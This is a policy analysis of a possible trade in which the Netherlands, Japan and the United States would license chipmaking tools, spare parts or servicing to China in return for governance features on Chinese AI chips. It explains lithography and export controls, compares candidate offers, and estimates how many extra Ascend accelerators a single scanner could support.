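# Offering China access to chipmaking tools in exchange for governance features on its AI chips

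## Chipmaking tools, the controls on them, and the exchange under discussion

The United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful specialised chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and together with the Netherlands and Japan it restricts sales of the machines that make them. China now produces AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, but its chip factories (fabs) still depend on Dutch, Japanese and American equipment. Foreign governments could therefore offer a trade in which they would allow some sales of this equipment, and China would build functions into its AI chips that limit where the chips are and what they do, or that let outsiders verify this.

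Interest in such functions comes largely from people who think governments may one day want to restrain AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that this would require states to ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips go only to those centres. Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept such checks today. Even if they did, China would remain a difficulty, because a foreign government can attach conditions to the chips its companies export but not to the chips China makes for itself.

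### From wafer to AI chip

Chipmaking has three stages. A company such as Huawei or Nvidia designs the circuit. A fab then builds many copies of it on a silicon wafer, a disc 300mm across for advanced chips. Finally, a packaging plant cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and joins each AI processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data fast enough to keep it running. Foreign machines matter most at the fab stage. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) puts equipment at 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab.

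The fab builds the circuit layer by layer, transistors first and then the metal wiring above them. Each layer repeats roughly the same cycle. A deposition tool lays a thin film over the wafer, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A scanner shines light through a mask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern, to transfer the pattern to the resist. A developer washes part of the resist away, and an etch tool removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. Other machines polish and clean the surface, and implant ions to set the silicon's electrical behaviour. Inspection and metrology tools look for defects, measure the features and check that each layer lines up with the one below. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, and a fault in one layer can ruin all the work above it.

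ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan make the scanners. Tokyo Electron, also in Japan, makes resist coaters and etch, deposition and cleaning tools. The other large suppliers of etch and deposition tools are the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. KLA, also American, specialises in inspection. By McGuire's count, the five firms other than Nikon hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market. Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99 percent of the market for scanners and steppers, which are simpler machines of the same kind, in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. China's own toolmakers supply a small but growing part of what its fabs need. The machines also need regular maintenance, calibration, software and spare parts, so the foreign suppliers keep a role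 after the sale.

### How 193nm light makes 7nm-class chips

Engineers call each generation of chipmaking process a node and name it by a nominal size, such as 7nm. Smaller sizes indicate more advanced processes, though they no longer match any dimension on the chip. On the 7nm process that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC introduced in 2018, the finest metal lines repeat about every 40nm and the fins that form the transistors about every 30nm. TSMC made those chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, even though its 193nm wavelength is several times longer than either spacing.

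A standard formula gives the finest detail that a scanner can print in one exposure:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution here means half the pitch, where pitch is the distance at which a pattern of lines repeats. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. In air it cannot exceed 1, and the best dry DUV scanners reach about 0.93. A DUV immersion scanner holds a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, and because water bends light more than air does, the aperture rises to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the mask, the illumination and the chemistry of the resist. Its physical minimum is 0.25 for a single exposure of dense lines, and 0.28 is demanding but workable. An immersion scanner can therefore resolve about 40nm (0.28 × 193nm / 1.35), which gives a pitch of 80nm, twice what a 7nm-class chip needs for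 its finest wiring.

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner solves the problem by using light with a shorter wavelength, 13.5nm. Even with a modest aperture of 0.33 and a k1 of 0.3, it resolves about 12nm. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and in 2019 the Dutch government stopped granting licences to export them to China, as CSIS notes.

The other solution is multipatterning, which builds one fine layer out of several coarser steps. In its simplest form, the fab prints and etches half of the lines, then prints and etches the other half in the gaps. A second method, self-aligned double patterning, relies on the etch and deposition tools. The scanner prints temporary lines 80nm apart. A deposition tool covers them with a thin film, and an etch tool strips the film from every flat surface, leaving it only on the two sides of each line. The fab then removes the temporary lines, leaving two thin walls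 where each one stood. These walls repeat every 40nm and serve as the mask for etching the layer beneath. Repeating the process divides the original pitch by four, so a pattern printed at 120nm becomes fins at 30nm. Further exposures cut the long parallel lines into the segments that a circuit needs.

Printing a layer in several passes takes more time and equipment, and it lowers yield, the share of chips that work. A layer that an EUV scanner prints in one exposure may need three or four passes through an immersion scanner, and a scanner that must expose each wafer four times for a layer gets through a quarter as many wafers in a day. Each pass also needs its own deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, so China's output of AI chips depends on its stock of etch and deposition tools as well as on its scanners. Successive patterns must line up to within a few nanometres, and if every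 added step spoiled half a percent of the chips, twenty added steps would spoil about a tenth of them. These demands also limit how advanced the chips can be. McGuire judged in November 2025 that China could not make anything better than 7nm at scale, and that if it managed to make 5nm chips without EUV, yields would be very low.

### The controls in force

American controls on chipmaking began in 2018, when the first Trump administration put the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to block exports of EUV scanners to China, and in 2020 it listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The Biden administration went much further in October 2022 with rules aimed at all advanced chipmaking in China. In January 2023 it reached an agreement with the Netherlands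 and Japan, which some officials preferred to call an "understanding", CSIS reported. It tightened the rules again in 2023 and December 2024. The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and has bargained over some of them.

The resulting system bars all Chinese buyers from getting some tools that are highly specific to advanced chips. Many other tools can make old or new chips, and the restriction on these depends on whether the fab is advanced. American rules treat a fab as advanced if it makes logic chips, which include AI processors, at the 14nm or 16nm node or better. Memory chips have separate thresholds. The table follows McGuire's account of November 2025. McGuire worked on these controls in government and was urging Congress to tighten them, so he gives more attention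 to the gaps than to the parts that work.

| | American rules | Dutch and Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to any buyer in China | Bar EUV scanners and a list of other tools necessary for advanced chips, along with components specially designed for them | Match the American list; like it, they leave out certain DUV scanners |
| Sales to advanced Chinese fabs | Bar all American tools, including non-advanced ones | Bar some additional advanced tools but allow non-advanced ones |
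| Servicing | Bar US persons from servicing any equipment at advanced fabs | Largely allow it, including on site |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Bar sales to most of the major firms | Allow them, except components specially designed for tools on the country-wide list |

The differences are widest in the third and fourth rows. SMIC South, which runs China's largest 7nm production line, has lost all access to American technology, but McGuire reports that it still receives tools and maintenance from allied countries. He cites a congressional investigation that found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese entities that American firms could not sell to, while their total revenue from China grew by half. Washington could in principle control these sales through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign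 goods made with American technology. But Washington exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from the rule's provisions on tools.

Scanners are the other large gap. China bought 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, about 70 percent of the company's worldwide total by McGuire's figures, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Restrictions that apply only to certain fabs are also hard to enforce without knowing what each fab makes. CSIS explains that under the 2022 rules, SMIC could buy general-purpose American tools for its 28nm lines but not for its 14nm lines. McGuire names new SMIC sites that the company describes as 28nm but that he believes are operating well below that.

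Several of these rules are changing. A rule that would extend the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies has been on hold since November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, prolonged the pause to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the Bureau introduced new rules on remote access to AI chips and on the design and fabrication of advanced ones, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises. The MATCH Act, a bill to write tool controls into statute and press allies to match them, was still a proposal in late November 2026, and the Dutch trade minister was working to stop it, as Ma (2026) reported in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* for the Chinese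 state newspaper *Global Times*.

### Governance features, and why export conditions miss Chinese chips

Governance features are functions built into an AI chip that limit where and how it is used, or let others verify this. Attestation is a cryptographically signed report from the chip on its identity, state or workload. Location verification uses a server at a known place, which sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150km away. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes usage limits such as a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would stop a buyer from combining them into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Another is an offline licence that runs down as the chip computes, and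 halts or slows the chip when nothing is left.

Tamper protection keeps the owner from disabling the other governance features. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which the AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second processor that observes everything going in and out. If someone breaks the seal, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign its reports, and it can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Many commercial chips can already attest to the software they run, but CNAS warns that commercial versions are not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A government that owns the data centre would be such an attacker. Petrie and colleagues expect a version secure against states to take several years.

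Most near-term proposals would use export licences to spread these features. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department exempt chips with approved features from new restrictions. The Chip Security Act would have the department require location verification; members of Congress introduced the bill in 2025 (Axios, *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, 2025). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) groups the checks that governments could introduce within about a year by whether they verify a chip's location, user or use.

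All of these depend on a shipment that a government can refuse. There is no such shipment when Huawei designs a chip in China, a Chinese fab makes it and a Chinese data centre installs it. The US government still claims some legal authority over such chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Bureau of Industry and Security judged in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of American controls, and warned that using them would also be a violation. That may deter foreign buyers, but it doesn't change the chip's design. Only the Chinese government can require Huawei to add a feature, and it could later withdraw the requirement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) acknowledges that no technical mechanism stops a country that can make its own chips from going back to chips without the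 features. China would have to want to keep them, and access to chipmaking tools is meant to give it a reason to.

### The exchange

Under the exchange, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would license the supply of specified chipmaking tools, parts or servicing to specified Chinese fabs for a limited period. The candidates are DUV immersion scanners, etch and deposition tools, spare parts and maintenance. EUV scanners are excluded. In return, China would require agreed governance features on every AI chip made on its territory that exceeds an agreed performance level, and it would allow enough inspection for the other governments to confirm that the chips have them. The licences would end if China stopped complying.

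The obligation has to cover every fab in China. If it covered only the fabs that received new tools, China could use the new equipment for ordinary work and make unmonitored AI chips elsewhere with the scanners it already owns. Even an obligation on every fab would not cover the AI chips already in Chinese data centres or those brought in from abroad.

The exchange competes with two simpler policies. One is to deny China the tools. McGuire wants to ban sales to China of every tool that can process 300mm wafers, arguing that tools are America's strongest point of leverage and that its tolerance for failure should be very low. The other is to supply the tools without asking for anything in return. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* partly supports this option, arguing that tool controls have done major collateral damage to American toolmakers, which are among the few US companies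 still doing advanced manufacturing in this industry. The exchange would let China make more chips than denial would, but it would ask Beijing for governance features on its AI chips in return.

No government or author appears to have proposed this exact trade. The closest position is probably Barnett's, that governments should let chipmaking tools spread only to "jurisdictions likely to comply with some future verification regime". This is a test of who may buy the tools, and Barnett's broader advice is to keep the supply chain concentrated, which counts against selling new tools to China. But if China accepted governance features and inspections, it would be close to passing the test.

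Other work on international AI agreements describes parts of the exchange but does not combine them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists equipment restrictions, fab inspections and checks that new chips carry governance features as separate measures. Aarne and Petrie propose registering individual chipmaking tools and using random inspections to confirm that each is still on its registered production line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty led by the United States and China that combines export controls on chipmaking inputs with tracking of new chips. Under that treaty, each side gains assurance about the other's restraint, but neither is offered tools in exchange. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes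 market access as an incentive for manufacturers to embed governance modules, but the access is for finished chips, not chipmaking tools.

Washington has already loosened chip controls in exchange for concessions or money. In July 2025 it dropped licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. In August it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds, and in December President Trump announced that the far stronger H200 could be sold to approved Chinese buyers for 25 percent. FDD (2025), a think tank opposed to the H200 deal, described it as a danger to the whole system of controls. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) reported that Beijing wanted controls relaxed as part of a wider deal and complained that the existing ones hindered Chinese firms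 in making their own AI chips. Tools have entered the bargaining at least indirectly. A researcher cited in Export Compliance Daily's *US Seems 'Hesitant' to Control Chip Equipment to Avoid Hurting China Talks* (2025) thought the administration was holding back new tool controls to protect the talks.

Jake Sullivan, who as national security adviser oversaw much of the Biden-era tightening, told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". That rules out this exchange and any other. The Congressional Research Service reports a narrower complaint from other former officials, that the government is giving up national security decisions in return for trade concessions or revenue. This complaint has less force against a deal in which China offers a security measure in return, provided that the measure works on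 chips China controls from design to data centre.

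## Choosing what to offer: scanners, etch and deposition tools, parts or servicing

An offer is worth something to Beijing only if it gives Chinese fabs equipment or services they couldn't otherwise get. They already buy a lot of equipment abroad. By McGuire's figures, the three large American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion. The exporting governments can therefore bargain only with equipment and services that they withhold now or that Beijing expects them to withhold soon.

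Further restrictions are expected mostly because of the MATCH Act. The House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was introduced in April. It would make it policy to refuse licences for all DUV immersion scanners, and several kinds of etch and deposition tool, anywhere in China. It would also end foreign servicing at advanced Chinese fabs and at any facility linked to SMIC, Huawei or certain other companies. Washington would first press its allies to adopt the same rules. If an ally had not done so after 150 days, Washington would apply the rules to that ally's exports itself, though officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

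Beijing has reason to discount this threat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* from the newsletter ChinaTalk. In late November, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reported that lawmakers then planned to attach it to the annual defence bill. But on 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had warned that the proposal was too broad and might slip to 2027.

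If the bill passed, the items on the list would count as withheld, but ChinaTalk argues that no later administration could lift the controls on its own. American negotiators would need Congress to lift the controls on anything they wanted to offer, so the threat of controls is easiest to trade away while the bill is still pending.

The table sorts the main items by what Chinese buyers can get in December 2026.

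| Present position | Items | What a government could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Already sold, including to advanced fabs | Dutch and Japanese servicing; many non-advanced Japanese tools | A promise not to stop |
| Sold to some fabs | ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i scanners; general-purpose American etch, deposition and inspection tools, with their parts and servicing | Sales to the fabs now excluded |
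| Barred to Chinese buyers | ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners; American tools on the country-wide list; EUV scanners | A first licence, or a renewed one |

The items also differ in when China would receive the benefit. A fab gets the full scanner on delivery and can keep using it after relations worsen, whereas repair visits and replacement lasers arrive over time and a government can stop them. Most machines also need support after the sale, so the seller's government could take back some of their value by ending that support. The longer a tool can run without support, the less of its value the government could take back.

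### Newer immersion scanners

According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), its NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion scanners have needed a Dutch export licence since 7 September 2024, and the NXT:2000i and all later immersion models already needed one. ASML previously had to apply to the US government for licences to export the two older models.

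Some scanners that require an export licence can still be sold to China, and in practice the cutoff falls between the 1980i and the 2000i. After the first Dutch restrictions in 2023, ASML told its Chinese customers not to expect licences for its most advanced DUV machines from January 2024, according to a Reuters report in AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had also withdrawn part of a licence already granted for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The same statement said American restrictions on mid-range immersion scanners applied to a limited number of advanced facilities. Other Chinese fabs can still buy the 1970i and 1980i, which probably made up most of the 90 immersion scanners that China bought in 2024.

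The main advantage of a 2000i over a 1980i is overlay, the accuracy with which it places one pattern on top of another. American rules set the dividing line at an overlay error of 1.5nm. Multipatterning depends on close alignment, so a 2000i would improve China's 7nm-class yields and make attempts at 5nm less wasteful. It would also let a fab process more wafers. It would not print finer lines in a single exposure, because the two scanners have the same wavelength and aperture.

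The governments could instead offer more 1970i and 1980i machines to the fabs that cannot buy them. This would add capacity without improving overlay, and it might not add much, because SMIC can already buy tools for some of its sites. *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025) reported that American officials worried about such tools ending up at SMIC's restricted plants. If SMIC does move equipment there, a licence for those plants would mostly save it some trouble. The older models would become a much stronger offer if the MATCH Act passed, because the bill covers immersion scanners regardless of their overlay.

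Scanners are the machines on the list that China would find hardest to replace. McGuire told Congress that a fab using only Chinese equipment probably couldn't make chips more advanced than 90nm, a generation that reached the market in 2004. ASML's chief executive has said China is 10 to 15 years from building EUV scanners like ASML's, but that forecast is a poor guide to when China will have its own immersion scanner. Nikon is the only foreign supplier of immersion scanners besides ASML, so Japan would have to agree to any limit on the number of machines. Otherwise, Nikon could sell China more than the agreement allowed.

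Selling China more immersion scanners would give its engineers fairly little new to copy. Chinese fabs already own large numbers of the older models, and some received 2000i-generation machines before the licences stopped. The larger drawback is that a scanner lasts for years, and once it is running in a Chinese fab, the Dutch government can withhold parts and support but cannot get the machine back.

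### American etch, deposition and inspection tools

The US bars most American tools only from advanced Chinese fabs, sixteen of which it has put on the Entity List, so for many tools an offer would change only which Chinese fabs could buy them. Under such an offer, SMIC South's 7nm line could buy the same Lam Research etch tool that a 28nm line can order today.

Sources disagree about how much China needs foreign etch and deposition tools. McGuire says the five big foreign toolmakers hold the whole market for advanced ones. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese tools of both kinds are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may process fewer wafers an hour and Chinese companies could not quickly build enough to replace the foreign tools that fabs use. Market share probably overstates China's dependence, because fabs tend to stay with a machine that works even when a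 usable alternative exists. An American offer is also worth less because Tokyo Electron still sells non-advanced tools to fabs that the American companies cannot supply.

The House bill contains a useful test for finding the exceptions. It covers tools that no "country of concern" makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Officials would have to apply the test to most tools, but the bill itself names three types besides immersion scanners:

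- **Through-silicon via tools** etch and fill the vertical connections that run through a stack of memory chips. High-bandwidth memory depends on them, so selling them could raise China's output of complete AI chips even if it made no more processors.
- **Cryogenic etch tools** cut very deep, narrow holes in a chilled wafer. Their main use is in flash memory, which stores data and is not the scarce part of an AI chip. A licence for them could be valuable to a Chinese memory company such as YMTC while adding little to AI chip production.
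- **Cobalt deposition tools** lay down metal for the finest wiring and contacts in advanced processors, so they bear directly on the chips that the exchange is meant to govern.

American companies have their strongest position in inspection. McGuire attributes the entire market for advanced inspection and metrology tools to the same five foreign firms, and KLA is the specialist among them. These tools show engineers which step is causing defects, so they can correct it before it spoils more wafers. This would help a fab whose yields suffer from long multipatterning sequences, possibly soon after installation.

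All of these machines are lasting assets, and they are at greater risk of being copied than scanners. China already has capable makers of etch and deposition tools, including AMEC, NAURA and Piotech, whose engineers would know what to look for in a better foreign machine. A licence for SMIC South would add little to that risk for models that unlisted fabs can already buy. The added risk would be much higher for tools on the country-wide list, which Chinese toolmakers have had fewer chances to examine.

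### Spare parts and components

An offer of parts should distinguish between spare parts and components. Fabs buy spare parts to keep their foreign machines running, while Chinese toolmakers buy components, such as vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators, gas-delivery units and precision stages, to build their own machines.

Washington bars American spare parts from advanced fabs. Dutch rules are less strict. In September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed that ASML needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted scanners already sold to China, AJOT reported. The requirement covers parts, software and technology developed specially for those machines, which include the 1970i and 1980i. The Dutch government could therefore slow or stop an important part of ASML's support without waiting for the MATCH Act.

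The laser in a DUV scanner is one test of how far China could manage without foreign suppliers. It produces 193nm light by sending an electrical discharge through a gas mixture containing argon and fluorine. The gas and the parts around it wear out, and an engineer has to replace them. The established laser suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese replacement and describes an active trade in parts from unauthorised vendors, some of them working from leaked designs. It concludes that nobody knows how well Chinese fabs would cope without the original suppliers.

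ChinaTalk also finds the MATCH Act vague on whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers if ASML had to withdraw. The House bill, as introduced, looks stricter. It would prohibit sending a covered fab any item subject to American export rules, which it defines to include foreign goods with any amount of controlled American content. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do the minimum to enforce the act.

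Spare parts are a continuing supply only if the fab cannot stockpile them. A fab that received five years' worth of laser parts in the first year would have something close to a lasting asset. Suppliers could prevent this by delivering parts only as old ones wear out and collecting the old ones in return. They might also exclude parts simple enough for a Chinese machine shop to reproduce, since these would give the foreign governments little leverage over the fab.

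Components for Chinese toolmakers are a poor choice. The United States and Japan are the largest suppliers, and McGuire notes that toolmakers often design machines to accept competing components from several companies. Permission to buy the barred American components could be worth a great deal to Beijing over a decade, but it would help China replace the foreign machines on which the exchange depends. Foreign governments would then lose the means to keep the governance features in place.

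### Servicing

Fabs run day and night, and an idle machine can hold up every wafer that needs it. ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore keep full-time engineers at their customers' sites to carry out scheduled maintenance, diagnose faults and replace worn parts. On a scanner, the engineers also correct drift by printing test patterns, measuring how far each has landed from its intended position, and adjusting the machine until the error is small enough for production. After replacing part of the laser, they must recheck the light and the alignment. Specialists elsewhere can help by studying the machine's data, and software updates fix faults or improve its control.

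The House bill defines servicing even more broadly. Its list includes installation, repair, calibration and firmware updates, whether in person or remote, as well as training, customisation, "process adjustments" and the transfer of best practices for maintenance. Repair and calibration keep a machine within its specification, whereas training and process advice give China knowledge it would keep. The governments could therefore offer to license repair and calibration while continuing to withhold most of the training and advice.

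Most of the people who service these tools in China are Chinese. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire locally and toolmakers commonly use subcontractors, although ASML sends some specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere. If the companies left, Chinese fabs could hire many of the same engineers, but would find it harder to replace the official parts, the software and the specialists abroad. ChinaTalk cites expert predictions that unsupported tools would stop working within a year, but thinks the fabs would not stop suddenly. McGuire thinks that China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. ChinaTalk partly agrees, since it regards scanners as the machines that China would struggle most to keep running or replace.

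What each government can offer depends on what its companies are already doing. Washington could lift its ban and let Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA resume support at advanced Chinese fabs, which would be a real change and wouldn't require a Dutch or Japanese licence. But this may not be worth much, because allied suppliers have already helped SMIC South expand capacity and improve yields without American support, according to McGuire.

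ASML and Tokyo Electron never stopped servicing their tools in China, so the Netherlands and Japan can offer only a promise not to end that servicing. Beijing would have to believe that they might otherwise end it. Two former officials told Hawkins and colleagues that the Biden administration reached a handshake agreement with the Dutch to limit maintenance in China, but that the Dutch backed away from it after Trump won the 2024 election. The Trump administration took the matter up again with the Dutch and the Japanese in early 2025.

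Since then the Dutch government has opposed such limits in public. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", Quell reported, and both he and the prime minister have promised to do everything they can to get the MATCH Act scrapped. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The threat to servicing thus comes from Washington, since the Dutch government says it wants servicing to continue. Beijing could reasonably refuse to make concessions in return for a Dutch promise to do what the Dutch already intend to do. It would have more reason to make them if the United States joined the promise and agreed not to force the Dutch and Japanese companies out.

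Advocates of denial have their best argument against a promise to continue servicing. McGuire expects that ending allied servicing would gradually reduce China's existing capacity to make advanced chips, and that with servicing China may be able to keep its 7nm production going for the foreseeable future. The promise would add no new machines, but it would give up the only measure under discussion that could reduce the output of machines already in China. It is a small concession compared with present policy, but a large one to anyone who thinks the United States can and should end the servicing.

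### Comparing the offers

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that the present rules stay in force except where the table mentions a threat. "Risk of copying" means the risk that China would learn something from the offer that it can't already learn from the equipment it has.

| Offer | Immediate value to China | Revocability | Added risk of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i or later scanners | High: better overlay, more capacity and no Chinese equivalent | Low for the machine; higher for its support | Low to moderate |
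| NXT:1970i and 1980i scanners for excluded fabs | Moderate: more capacity, less if SMIC can already move machines between sites | Low for the machine; higher for its support | Low |
| American etch and deposition tools | Moderate: Japanese and Chinese tools can do much of the work | Low | Low for models already sold in China; high for barred ones |
| American inspection tools | High where yields are poor | Low | Moderate |
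| Spare parts | High for scanners, lower for etch and deposition tools | High if the fab cannot stockpile them | Moderate |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Low at first, rising over several years | Moderate | High |
| American servicing | Low to moderate | High | Low for repair; higher for training and process advice |
| Continued Dutch and Japanese servicing | High if Beijing believes the threat, otherwise almost none | High | Low |

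Scanner parts and servicing look like the best core of an offer, because China would find them hard to replace and the foreign governments could halt the supply. They may not be enough to persuade Beijing, because China already receives most of them. In that case, the governments could add a small number of newer scanners or inspection tools and accept that they would not get these back.

EUV scanners would be the most tempting addition to an offer, which is why proposals normally leave them out. More immersion scanners would mainly let China make more of the chips it can already make, whereas an EUV scanner would remove the main obstacle to making 5nm and better chips at scale. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes a limit to how far Chinese chipmakers can go with older equipment without EUV.

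The US government is also unlikely to license an EUV machine for China for political reasons, given how strongly it reacted to the suspicion that a single one was there. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied this, according to Gore-Langton (2026), *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*.

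On the other hand, EUV scanners are so complex, with more than 100,000 parts each by McGuire's count, that a Chinese fab would probably depend on ASML to keep one working. That would make it easy to stop production after a breach, but Chinese engineers could still take the idle machine apart and study it.

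## Estimating how many AI chips the tools would add

A government weighing an offer needs to know how many extra AI chips the tools would let China make. The calculation is simple for scanners, because a scanner's speed caps the number of wafers a fab can pattern. It is harder to tell whether a shortage of scanners is what limits Chinese output. In late 2026 it mostly isn't, because China is short of high-bandwidth memory. Until it has more memory, extra scanners would add few finished AI chips.

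### From scanner hours to wafers

The number of wafers that one scanner can support is:

wafers per month = throughput × hours × utilisation / immersion exposures per wafer

Throughput is the scanner's rated speed. ASML (2015) announced the NXT:1980Di, a version of the 1980i, at 275 wafers an hour, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* product page lists 330 for a newer version. The models that China can't buy are no faster than the 1980Fi. Raaijmakers (2021) gave 275 for the NXT:2000i and 295 for the NXT:2050i. Each pass through the machine counts as one wafer in these figures, so a wafer that needs 35 exposures counts 35 times.

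Utilisation is the share of the month that the scanner spends printing at its rated speed. ASML's product page for the *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* advertises uptime above 97 percent, but utilisation will be lower because a working scanner also has to wait for wafers, change masks and print test patterns, and some layers need slower exposures than the rating assumes. A range of 50 to 85 percent, with a central estimate of 70, seems reasonable.

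The number of exposures is the least certain input, because SMIC doesn't publish it. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a count of roughly 19 multipatterning masks in a DUV-only 7nm process, from the transistors up to the second metal layer, compared with about 10 in a similar process with some EUV layers. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives measurements for the layers above, from a Huawei phone processor taken apart for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The third metal layer has a pitch of 44nm, which needs double patterning, and the next three, at about 80nm, need one exposure each. Adding these layers and the vertical connections between them brings the total to about 30, and a few single exposures among the transistors bring it to about 35.

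The total could easily be higher. A contributor to the industry forum SemiWiki counted four exposures for each of the two lowest metal layers in SMIC's earlier 7nm processes, one to print the lines and three to cut them. The calculation below uses totals of 28, 35 and 45.

With the middle values, a scanner supports 275 × 720 × 0.7 / 35 wafers, or about 4,000 a month.

### From wafers to finished accelerators

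A die is a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, joins two logic dies of about 400mm² each. Its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, used two of about 665mm². A standard approximation for a 300mm wafer, with A as the die's area in square millimetres, allows for the partial dies lost at the edge:

dies per wafer = π × 150² / A − π × 300 / √(2A)

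This gives about 143 dies for the 950 and 80 for the 910C.

Some of those dies will have a fatal defect. If defects fall at random, the share without one is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC's 7nm defect density at about 0.14, roughly twice that of TSMC's comparable processes. If the unit is defects per square centimetre, that implies a yield of 57 percent for a 950 die and 39 percent for a 910C die. *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?*, a weaker source, gives a figure close to the 910C result. It puts Ascend yields at 40 percent in early 2025, up from 20 percent, with a target of 60. Yields of 20 and 60 percent convert to 38 and 74 percent on the smaller 950 die, and these are the low and high cases here.

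The low case may be closer to the truth for SMIC's newest process. In one illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of phone processors work. At the same defect density, only about 35 percent of 950 dies would work. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 because of this problem.

Finally, a packaging plant has to join two good dies to their memory without breaking anything. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports CSIS's finding that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived this step. Epoch AI assumes 80 percent. The high case of 90 percent is an assumption, as are the ranges for utilisation and exposures.

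| One scanner, making only Ascend 950s | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (wafers an hour) | 275 | 275 | 330 |
| Hours in a month | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Utilisation | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| **Wafers a month** | 2,200 | 3,960 | 7,210 |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| Die yield | 38% | 57% | 74% |
| **Good dies a month** | 120,000 | 323,000 | 763,000 |
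| Packaging yield | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| **Accelerators a month** | 45,000 | 129,000 | 343,000 |
| **Accelerators a year** | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | 4.1 million |

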